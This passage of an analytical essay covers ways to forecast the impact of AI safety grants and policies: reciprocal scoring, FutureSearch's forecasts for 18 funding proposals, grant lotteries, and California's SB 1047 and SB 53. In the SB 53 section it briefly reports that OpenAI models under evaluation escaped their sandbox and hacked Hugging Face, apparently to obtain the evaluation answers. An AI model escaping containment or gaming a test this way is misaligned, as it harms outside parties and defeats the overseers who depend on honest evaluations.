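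The same article argues that matching the best published research would not be very impressive anyway, because a forecaster could do it by copying the results. Karger and colleagues chose policies that other researchers had already studied extensively. Their forecasters drew on published epidemiological models, and the two teams could read the same papers even though they couldn't talk to each other.

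### Shared errors and private knowledge

Reciprocal scoring can't penalize a mistake that both teams make. If everyone relies on a model that underestimates deaths by 100,000, both medians will be about 100,000 too low and everyone will win a good prize. This is why it matters so much that the theoretical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes people's information is right on average.

Forecasts of AI progress provide a real example of a shared error. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Suppose someone in 2022 privately believed the right figure was 30%. If forecasts are scored against the outcome, reporting 30% earns a penalty of 0.49 and copying the 2.3% earns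 0.95. If they are scored on closeness to the superforecasters' forecast, the penalties are 0.08 and zero, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this person for reporting the less accurate forecast.

Private knowledge creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language that nobody on the other team understands has an incentive to ignore it, because it won't affect that team's median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such knowledge rare. If each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. For a team of twelve, the size they used, the chance is 28%. Even when one person finds the article, that person must convince enough teammates to change the median.

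After the tournament, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average. Seven of the 19 gave the reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

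Karger and colleagues also have answers to the other ways of cheating or slacking:

- **Expecting the other team to be biased:** recruit only people with strong records, so that nobody has much reason to expect a bias.
- **Laziness:** require visible contributions to team discussions, and have outside judges reward good written reasoning.
- **Collusion:** keep team membership anonymous, use more than two teams, and watch how people reach their answers.

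These precautions are reasonable, but the one against bias works only if all the forecasters know that the others are accurate. Astral Codex Ten notes that in a group with many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak forecasters' answer, and the whole group will converge on it. A good record on elections or oil prices may also be poor evidence of how biased a forecaster will be on a question nobody has ever answered.

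### From short questions to unanswerable ones

The case for using reciprocal scoring on questions that never resolve is that it worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions that resolved within a month. But the experiment used quantities such as oil prices and temperatures, for which anyone can look up past values and forecasters have had years of feedback. Forecasters have had no such feedback on how a policy would change the risk from AI, so their consensus on that may be less reliable.

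The same tournament allowed a partial test, because participants made both short-run and long-run forecasts. Their accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. A good short-run record therefore gives little help in choosing between people who disagree about long-run questions, though this doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

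The tournament's organizers had also asked participants to predict each other's long-run forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this most accurately put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well plausibly understand the opposing arguments best, which would favor the lower estimates.

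The pattern may arise partly because people tend to assume that others agree with them. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so someone who believed 1% and assumed that everyone agreed would predict the superforecasters very well without understanding anyone's arguments. Someone who believed 20% and made the same assumption would do badly, even if 20% was closer to the truth.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting events. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. They propose pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback now and researchers can later compare the two scores. That is sensible, but researchers can never make this comparison for questions about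 policy effects, because those effects can't be observed.

### Other ways to score without an outcome

Researchers have proposed many other scoring rules for questions whose answers nobody can check. In *peer prediction*, a person reports a judgment, and the organizer turns it into a forecast of what another person will report. The first person's score depends on how well that forecast matches the second person's report. Suppose 20% of research papers are good, and a reviewer likes 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. The next reviewer then has a 50% chance of liking a paper that the first reviewer liked, and a 33% chance of liking one that the first disliked. The organizer uses the 50% forecast when the first reviewer says "good" and the 33% forecast when the first says "bad". Each reviewer does best on average by telling the truth, provided that the other does too.

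But if both reviewers always say "bad", the forecast for "good" is always 33%, "good" never occurs, and the Brier score is 0.11. Honest reviewers average 0.23, and lower is better, so they would score better by lying together. Gao and colleagues ran a simple repeated game of this kind and, according to Lehmann, found that players soon learned to coordinate on untruthful answers. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so the result may understate how well the method works.

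The *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for an opinion and a prediction of how others will answer, so the organizer doesn't need to know figures such as the 20% above. Most experiments on it have told participants only that honest answers would earn them more, so they tested the effect of that statement instead of the payment rule. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for policy, science or business. The most encouraging result for people who study catastrophes is Atanasov and colleagues' finding that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did.

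The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed deals with the problem of private knowledge more directly. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

*r* ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)),

where *q* is the person's forecast, *q*₀ is the forecast before it and *r* is the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the market ends at 25% and loses 0.037 if it ends at 10%. If nobody ever changes the forecast, nobody earns anything, so the laziest strategy doesn't pay.

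Here a forecaster who has read the obscure article has a reason to use it, because later forecasters will see her number and can infer that she knows something. By the time the market closes, so many others have added information that she can't gain much by misleading them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the true answer. Two people who read the same mistaken paper violate the last condition, so shared errors remain. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective intelligence in science*, add that people would need perfect Bayesian reasoning to work out what others know from a market price, and propose a play-money market to draw out experts' information directly.

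When an answer is expensive but possible to find, a funder can avoid all of these difficulties by checking a random sample. In *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted how a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would judge a set of claims, and she then evaluated a random subset of them. Lehmann notes that honesty remains the best strategy as long as there is some chance that the organizer will check. A funder with thirty uptake predictions might pick three at random and pay someone to interview developers' staff about them, which would give forecasters a reason to predict all thirty carefully.

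### Two panels for the invented grant

No published study through 2026 appears to have used reciprocal scoring to estimate the effect of an AI policy or grant, although a 2022 report by Karger and colleagues proposed the method for judging policies to reduce existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts and incentives for truthful long-run forecasts among its work. A funder could still try reciprocal scoring on the invented $1 million grant.

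The funder would recruit two panels of ten people, each with some AI safety researchers and some superforecasters, and ask both panels about the same event: "By June 30, 2030, at least two of five named developers will state in a published safety report that they ran a test for hidden objectives, whoever built it, on a model before its release." Each panelist would give two probabilities, one supposing that the funder pays the team in January 2027 and one supposing that it gives the team nothing. The funder should tell panelists to suppose that it chooses at random, because otherwise a decision to pay would be evidence that the team is good. On the day of the decision, the two cases differ only in the payment, but they can diverge afterward. For example, if the team would probably find another funder by March without the payment, the panelists should take that into account.

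Suppose both panels' medians are about 45% with the grant and 38% without it, a difference of 7 points. The officer had given a 30% chance that two developers would use this team's test, so the 7-point difference suggests that in about three-quarters of those cases the developers would have used another team's test without the grant. If the other tests are equally good, the grant's estimated value falls from one in a million to about 0.23 in a million. The funder could not have learned this from the earlier predictions about the grant. If each panelist spends ten hours at $100 an hour, the two panels cost $20,000, or 2% of the grant.

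The grant's effect on the risk of catastrophe is still far too small to forecast directly. Even a 7-point change in adoption is small when many people answer in multiples of five, so panelists should give exact figures and explain the gap between them.

If the panels disagree, and one of them finds no difference, the funder knows that the estimate depends on whom it asks and should read both sides' reasons before deciding. Agreement is harder to interpret. The panelists may all have read the same proposal and few blog posts, and may all be wrong about how readily companies adopt outside tests. Including some skeptics on each panel won't fix this if everyone is paid to guess the middle view. The funder could instead score panelists on how well they predict each camp's views separately, a variant that Karger and colleagues discuss.

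The knowledge a funder most needs here is often private. A panelist might have heard that one of the five developers is already building its own test, and the payment rule gives that person a reason to leave this out of the prediction. As with the FAS impact scores, the funder could ask for each panelist's own belief as well as the prediction, and pay only for the prediction. If the two differed widely, the funder could call that panelist and ask why.

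One of the two forecasts will eventually resolve whether or not the funder makes the grant. The funder would learn little from one outcome, but it could use the same panelists for all ten grants in its strategy. If the panelists gave the ten funded outcomes an average probability of 45% and only one happened, the funder would know that they overestimate adoption, just as the missed baselines showed that the pandemic forecasters had underestimated deaths. It still would not know whether the 7-point difference between the two forecasts was right.

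## Forecasts with and without the money: 18 AI safety proposals in 2026

Two panels of experts at $20,000 are too expensive for a donor considering a $50,000 gift. In July and August 2026, the company FutureSearch tried the same comparison with software. Its AI forecaster estimated how likely each of 18 real AI safety proposals was to succeed if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about a dollar each. FutureSearch reports the results in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, which is partly an advertisement because the company sells the forecaster. The forecasts resolve at the end of 2028.

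### One question for every proposal

FutureSearch used AI agents to search Manifund, where people post projects for donors, and similar places. It found about two dozen proposals and kept 18. To let a donor compare a lobbying campaign with a mathematics project, it chose to predict uptake, a compromise between predicting deliverables and predicting final impact. The prediction is that by December 31, 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. Citations in passing and attention on social media don't count.

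Each proposal then got its own version of the question. The version for Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for studying AI systems, requires two frontier developers or government AI safety institutes to document their use of its tools in official evaluations. The version for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, requires its campaign statements to list 250 sitting members of the European Parliament or of the national parliaments of G7 countries other than the United States. A signature is a public commitment, but it only loosely fits the word "costly".

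In the table, the amount is what each project still needed on July 31, and the last column is the gain from full funding divided by that amount.

| Proposal and outcome, in brief | Amount | No gift | Part | All | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp: 2 outputs adopted by safety groups | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% | 20.0 |
| Abram Demski: 2 safety groups adopt his research | $144,000 | 22% | 28% | 33% | 7.6 |
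| Thane Ruthenis: a safety group adopts his new work | $200,000 | 21% | 29% | 34% | 6.5 |
| Token taxes: an official document cites its memo | $370,000 | 41% | 52% | 62% | 5.7 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk: 2 outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 45% | 55% | 4.3 |
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians | $1 million | 39% | 54% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Apart Research: 2 outside groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 47% | 59% | 2.7 |
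| AI Digest: 3 citations by government or national media | $682,000 | 47% | 55% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Foresight Institute: 2 outputs adopted | $503,000 | 16% | 21% | 29% | 2.6 |
| AI Futures Project: 2 official uses of new materials | $456,000 | 43% | 47% | 52% | 2.0 |
| PauseAI US: 10 members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center: 2 official citations of its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% | 1.8 |
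| Evitable: 2 politicians or groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 71% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Palisade Research: 2 official citations of new findings | $1.13 million | 40% | 48% | 59% | 1.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside actor uses its new tools | $2.47 million | 11% | 16% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Timaeus: 2 outside groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Transluce: 2 official uses of its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 25% | 31% | 0.5 |
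| Forethought: 2 official documents act on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 15% | 21% | 0.3 |

FutureSearch left out community resources such as Mox and awareness projects such as the show Doom Debates because the question did not suit them, so a donor who worked from the list would not consider them. The remaining projects differ in how much they depend on the donor. Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI, already had a budget of several million dollars and would probably get its two citations without the donation.

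### Why a donor's own gift is evidence of success

Comparing forecasts with and without a gift can overstate the gift's effect, through the same kind of mistake that made mask mandates seem to kill people. Donors tend to fund projects that look likely to succeed, so a gift is evidence that a project is strong even if the money does nothing. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and succeed 60% of the time with the gift and 50% without it, while the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time with it and 10% without it. If the donor funds 80% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones, 52% of the funded projects and 18% of the unfunded ones succeed, so the money seems to add 34 percentage points instead of 10.

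FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes an employee asking Claude Opus 5, a language model, for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages, with and without a law that pauses the training of frontier models. The model answered 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing in 2026, and assumed that a shock big enough to make Congress pass it would probably also cause the damages. Both answers may well have been good forecasts, but a senator who read the difference as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk and vote against it.

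FutureSearch calls its remedy a "decision forecast", and limits it to decisions that meet four conditions:

1. **One specific person decides.** With a committee, the forecaster starts to wonder what events would have brought its members to agree.
2. **The decider supplies the context**, such as the grant application.
3. **The decision comes soon**, so the forecaster need not guess how the world will change first.
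4. **The decision is hard to reverse.** Otherwise "no gift" might mean "a gift next month".

The forecaster then receives a short instruction to imagine advising the decision maker, treat each amount as a separate hypothetical, and count everything that follows from it, including other funders' reactions.

In theory, the condition about context matters most. If the forecaster has read the same application that convinced the donor a project is strong, news of the gift adds no information about the project's strength, and the right answers are 60% and 50%. The remaining gap comes from what the donor knows and the forecaster doesn't, such as an awkward phone call with the founder. The instruction to treat each amount as a hypothetical should also help, if the model follows it.

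For the 18 proposals, the conditions held only in part because there was no donor. The forecaster worked from public web pages, FutureSearch contacted no applicants, and nobody added private knowledge. The donor's identity matters because the forecasts include other funders' reactions. According to FutureSearch, a public gift of $1 million to ControlAI would be a strong signal to them. A gift from Coefficient Giving would be a strong signal, but a stranger's gift would be a much weaker one, and an anonymous gift would not be a signal at all. A donor using the method should therefore write the identity into the question, as in "if this foundation publicly gives $250,000 in September". FutureSearch also accepts that there is no single causal forecast for a donation, since a donor may or may not want to count follow-on money.

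The evidence that the method works is thin. FutureSearch says its support for the method comes from practice rather than theory, and that the forecaster's written reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser. The company has tested the forecaster on thousands of other questions and reports that it beats off-the-shelf AI agents. But each of those tests compares one forecast with one outcome, so they could not reveal an error in the difference between the forecasts with and without the money, which is the estimate a donor needs. One cheap check would be to have the system predict the results of randomized trials that finished after its training data ends, since a trial measures the difference directly.

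FutureSearch compared its forecasts for three proposals with those of Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent given the same instructions. Assuming no gift, FutureSearch's system and Claude gave 21% and 25% for Transluce, 39% and 55% for ControlAI, and 11% and 28% for the GPAI Policy Lab, which develops ways to prove how an AI model was trained. FutureSearch found that Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and had treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent despite a disclaimer at the top saying otherwise. But for the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude found two favorable facts that FutureSearch's system had missed: the laboratory's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI Act, and enforcement of the relevant rules began in August 2026. The two no-gift forecasts for that proposal differ by 17 percentage points, while the estimated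 effect of a $2.47 million gift is 16 points. An error in the no-gift forecast need not carry over into the estimated effect, but two competent systems should agree more closely than that before anyone relies on estimated effects of 8 or 10 points.

### How the criteria drive the numbers

FutureSearch also published the reasoning behind each forecast, and most of it is about the resolution criteria rather than the merits of the projects. The recurring obstacle is that officials and AI companies rarely credit outsiders in writing. Forethought, a research group, already advises staff at frontier developers, and informal reports cite its work heavily, but neither counts because the criteria require two official documents that name its new research as a basis for action. As a result, $2.9 million in funding raises the probability of meeting the criteria only from 12% to 21%.

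Anthropic mentioned Docent, a Transluce tool, in the report that accompanied Claude 4, but no flagship report from Anthropic or OpenAI has named a Transluce tool since. Developers may still use the tools privately. In FutureSearch's analysis, extra money would help mainly by letting Transluce push for standards that require companies to disclose how they test their models. Much of the 10-point gain would therefore come from companies reporting what they already do. Better disclosure has some value, but a donor would be wrong to read the 10 points as more use of the tools.

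The officer's 30% for the uptake prediction in the invented grant for a test of hidden objectives looks too high. Transluce's prediction has nearly the same form and gets 31% only with almost $2 million, even though Transluce is an established laboratory, a frontier developer has already used its tools, and the prediction's criteria also count use by government institutes.

The date rule, which excludes work published before August 2026, matters almost as much. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, before then, so a congressional hearing that discusses it next year would not count. The rule also excludes the best-known experiments by Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems misbehave. The rule is sensible, because a gift made in August can't have caused work that already exists, but it means the forecasts leave out what a donor's money could do for older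 work, such as paying someone to explain *AI 2027* to legislators.

With full funding, the GPAI Policy Lab's prototypes would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2028, leaving a government institute or a developer at least a few months to use them before the question closes. With less money they would arrive later, and the same use in 2029 would resolve as "no". FutureSearch attributes most of the 16-point gain to this difference in timing. The gain therefore largely reflects a better chance of meeting a deadline that FutureSearch chose, and it might be much smaller if the question closed in 2031.

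PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, must get ten members of Congress to sign one letter with its name on it. Signatures on a treaty letter, a bill and a separate statement can't be added together, which helps to explain why its forecast rises only from 7% to 15%. ControlAI's criteria also limit which signatures count. Its Canadian page, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, lists one member of parliament as signing "on behalf of" the Bloc Québécois, which has 22 MPs, but the criteria count only people listed individually. They also exclude members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. After these exclusions, the forecaster put ControlAI's starting total at 120 to 130, so it needs about four more names a month for 29 months. The word "sitting" may also cause a dispute, since it isn't clear whether someone who signs in 2027 and loses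 an election in 2028 still counts.

The gift raises the Timaeus forecast only from 46% to 49%, because Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a nonprofit with far more money. Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, asked for funding in 2024. Its researchers later founded Resolution with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says Resolution will receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Another $589,000 would add less than 0.4% to that total. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that Abram Demski, a theorist with his own entry among the 18, has also joined Resolution. The forecaster had assumed that Demski's funding was secure only through 2026, so the forecast for him without the gift was out of date within months.

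The mergers could make the Timaeus prediction less likely to come true, even if they spread its methods faster. The prediction requires two *unaffiliated* groups to use the methods, and each researcher who joins Resolution stops being a possible outside user. A funder can avoid this by freezing the list of affiliated people on the day it writes the question.

### Choosing a threshold changes the apparent effect

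ControlAI has the largest gain in the table, 31 points, partly because FutureSearch set the bar at 250 signatories. FutureSearch estimated that a gift of $250,000 would bring 25 to 45 extra signatures. If the true figure is 35 and the final total follows a bell curve, the three published probabilities imply an average of about 224 signatories with no gift and 298 with $1 million, with a standard deviation of 92. The full gift would therefore add 74 signatures. The same increase would have produced a gain of about 16 points if the bar had been 150, or about 11 if it had been 400.

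Money appears to have a large effect when the threshold is close to the expected result, and little or none when the threshold is far above or below it. This is a good reason to forecast the quantity itself where there is one. A forecast of "seventy-four more signatures for $1 million" doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, and a donor could use it to consider whether a signature is worth $13,500.

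### Points per dollar

FutureSearch sorted its table by points gained and warned that the order does not imply worth. Dividing the points by cost reverses the order. AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which newcomers try out safety research, gains 10 points for $50,000, or 20 points per $100,000. ControlAI gains 31 points for $1 million, or 3.1 per $100,000, less than a sixth of the camp's rate.

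That follows only if the two successes are worth the same. A donor who thinks 250 parliamentarians on the record are worth seven times as much as two adopted research outputs should prefer ControlAI, and many people would put the ratio at seventy, or at zero. The shared question makes the probabilities comparable but doesn't account for how much each success is worth. The doubling scale that the Federation of American Scientists used is one way to add that. The camp's lead is also fragile. If the true gain were 3 points instead of 10, a small error compared with the disagreements with Claude, the camp would gain 6 points per $100,000, which is still more than ControlAI but less than Demski and Ruthenis.

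The partial gifts are more useful to a donor than the totals because the first dollars raise the chance of success the most. Partial gifts to all 18 projects would cost $3.3 million and add about 1.2 expected successes. Funding them all fully would cost another $12.5 million and add 1.4. A donor with $950,000 could pay for the whole camp and make partial gifts to seven other projects, for a total of 75 points, compared with 31 for ControlAI. The method doesn't measure whether those 75 points would reduce the risk from AI more than ControlAI's 31.

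### Why one portfolio can't test the effect

The probabilities in each column add up to the expected number of successes, which is 5.9 with no gifts and 8.5 with full funding. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of each total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the 18 proposals. That is 3.4 without the money and 3.7 with it, so the standard deviations are 1.8 and 1.9. The claimed effect, 2.6 more successes for $15.8 million, is only about 1.4 standard deviations.

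Suppose a donor funds every project and eight succeed. That result is about 1.7 times as likely if the funded forecasts are right as it is if the money did nothing and the unfunded forecasts are right. Someone who started at even odds between the two would now give the funded forecasts about a 64% chance of being right. But the money may have done nothing and the forecaster may have underrated the projects from the start, which one funded portfolio can't rule out.

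The outcomes aren't independent either. The forecaster lowered its estimates for most of the 18 proposals because governments and companies are reluctant to credit outsiders. If a new rule or a scandal changed that, many predictions would come true together. With a correlation of just 0.05 between each pair of outcomes, the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to 2.5, about as large as the effect.

More portfolios would reduce the noise. By the standard formula, nine funded and nine unfunded portfolios like this one, 324 proposals in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.6 successes. A large foundation could reach that number over several years. The way donors choose projects could also bias the comparison. On average, the forecaster gave these projects a 33% chance of success without the money and 47% with it. If donors always picked the better half of the applicants, and that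 half succeeded 47% of the time and the rest 33% regardless of funding, every forecast would look perfectly calibrated even though the money had no effect.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

A funder can use a lottery to keep its own judgment from skewing the comparison between funded and unfunded proposals. It funds the proposals it is sure about, rejects the ones it is sure it doesn't want, and draws lots among the rest. Later, a resolver who doesn't know which proposals won settles the same uptake question for winners and losers. The losers may find other money in the meantime, but FutureSearch's "no gift" forecast also includes other funders who step in, so the lottery measures the same difference that a decision forecast estimates.

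Several funders already choose at random among proposals above a quality threshold, mainly for other reasons. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and public funders in Ireland and New Zealand among them. The paper's objection is that a plain draw can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one that gets funded. Limiting the draw to a narrow band of proposals that the funder can't tell apart mostly avoids this problem.

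New Zealand ran the first trial of whether the money itself matters. In 2013, its Health Research Council began awarding "Explorer Grants" by lottery among proposals that passed peer review. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). Philip Clarke, a co-author, called the result inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

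FutureSearch's totals imply that full funding multiplies successes by 1.44, just above the top of both intervals. This doesn't refute FutureSearch's forecasts, because the settings and outcomes differ. Medical researchers in New Zealand mostly have salaries whether or not they win a grant, whereas a small AI safety nonprofit may depend on each grant to keep operating, and papers are a different outcome from uptake. Still, the only randomized evidence gives a donor no reason to assume the effect is large.

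*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), a British study, also found no significant difference in papers or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants. It did find a large gain in the successful applicants' later research income. The study relied on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, but the income gain fits FutureSearch's assumption that a gift attracts other gifts. The results for papers and citations are less encouraging about whether the extra money then leads to anything.

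The next results should come from the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences and has drawn lots for its small research grants since 2022. Its latest round made 244 awards, each worth up to £10,000, from more than 1,200 applications. About 60% of applications passed the quality threshold in earlier rounds. If that held, the draw split about 720 comparable proposals into 244 winners and about 476 losers, eight times as many people in a single round as in New Zealand. With a group that size, the Academy could detect a gap of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that the scheme will run to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to see what came of them. Barnett and Clarke are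 helping with the analysis.

Trials can take far longer than this if the outcome is remote. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical trial of whether a lottery chooses better medical research than a committee does, judged by benefit to patients. It would need 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications. One large funder would take about seven years to allocate the grants, and the final data would arrive around year 17. The trial might add only about £1 million in costs, since the funder would have given out the grants anyway. Comparing winners with losers on uptake after two years would take a fraction of the time, but the link from uptake to patient benefit, or to AI risk, would still rest on argument.

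The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) is less favorable to lotteries. The unit, a government team that experiments with research funding, ran simulations and trials and judged the evidence too weak to call lotteries a highly effective policy tool. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, gives one of the reasons. Even a gap of 0.2 of a mark suggests some difference between two proposals, and if 0.2 doesn't matter, it is hard to say why one mark or ten should. But the noise in reviewers' scores can be measured. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis of 2,705 Australian applications in which 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Only 9% of all the applications won every time. The unit was also asking whether a lottery is a good way to choose proposals. A funder can think it a mediocre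 way to choose and still use it for a few proposals each year to find out whether its money has any effect.

Wang's own study shows what a funder can learn by tracking the applicants it turned down. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang looked up the later citations of 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected and compared ways to give some of them a second chance. Picking the papers with the best average scores beat picking those with one very enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points, and the second method did about as well as a lottery. This is relevant to the Long-Term Future Fund manager's question about whether one enthusiast should be able to approve a grant. Citations of conference papers are a rough guide to the value of AI safety grants, and Wang could trace only about 70% of the rejected papers.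 But the fund could not have answered the question from its own scores without some record of the grants it refused.

No AI safety funder seems to have published a trial of this kind. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audited 17 training programs, including AI Safety Camp and Apart Research from FutureSearch's list, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, randomized or not. The programs that discussed what would have happened without them had asked their own participants. The audit proposes using scores the programs already hold to compare people just above the admission line with people just below it. This is weaker than a random draw because the groups may differ slightly, but it harms nobody and could begin with past cohorts. Most programs are too small to do this without pooling their data.

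A leader of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with senior mentors, objected to randomizing. He thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches people at most tasks, so even a slightly worse cohort would be a real loss. He also pointed out that the mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The objection about mentors is the hardest to answer. The one about time is weaker, because 18 months is shorter than the wait for any of FutureSearch's forecasts, and drawing lots among near-equal candidates would do little harm to the cohort if their scores don't show who is better.

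Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a program may exist mainly for its best three people, who are far above the cutoff. The auditor answered that those three are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data, and a random draw among applicants near the cutoff could not supply it. A funder could learn from the draw whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, or fund 20 proposals instead of 18, but not whether the program or the whole strategy is worthwhile.

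Such a trial needs a question that resolves from public records, as FutureSearch's does. A resolver could settle the question for the proposals that lost the draw without asking their founders, who have little reason to fill in a form for a funder that turned them down.

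## Predicting policy outcomes: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

A funder can't assign a law by lottery, as it can grants among twenty similar proposals, because a state either passes a bill or doesn't. Forecasts about legislation are still attractive because a governor's signature is public and dated, and it binds companies, unlike the parliamentary signatures ControlAI collects. But a forecast about a bill can turn out false while the cause behind the bill advances, or true while the cause stalls. Both happened in California with Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53, which dealt with frontier AI models.

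### From the vetoed bill to the signed one

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, outside groups that helped promote it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes an early version, which required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. The Assembly passed the final bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

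Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, even when they did simple tasks, and ignored smaller ones in risky settings. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, he announced the same day that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails".

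The group's report proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry it out, explains that under this approach companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. In July 2025 Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

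| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers adopt safety and security protocols | Large developers publish safety frameworks |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
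| Public computing | A cluster called CalCompute | A consortium to design CalCompute |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and adds protections for whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections.

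SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and had its first public test that July. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for the answers to their evaluation. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers a narrow class of incidents and excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's.

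Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened an investigation into the hack. He and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as enacting "speed limits".

### What the markets expected

Several forecasting sites ran questions on SB 1047. One was a market on Manifold, where people bet play money. On September 20, 2024, nine days before Newsom vetoed the bill, the market put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and neither at 6%, in which case the bill would become law automatically (Manifold, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*). The implied chance of the bill becoming law was therefore 23%, for a Brier score of 0.053.

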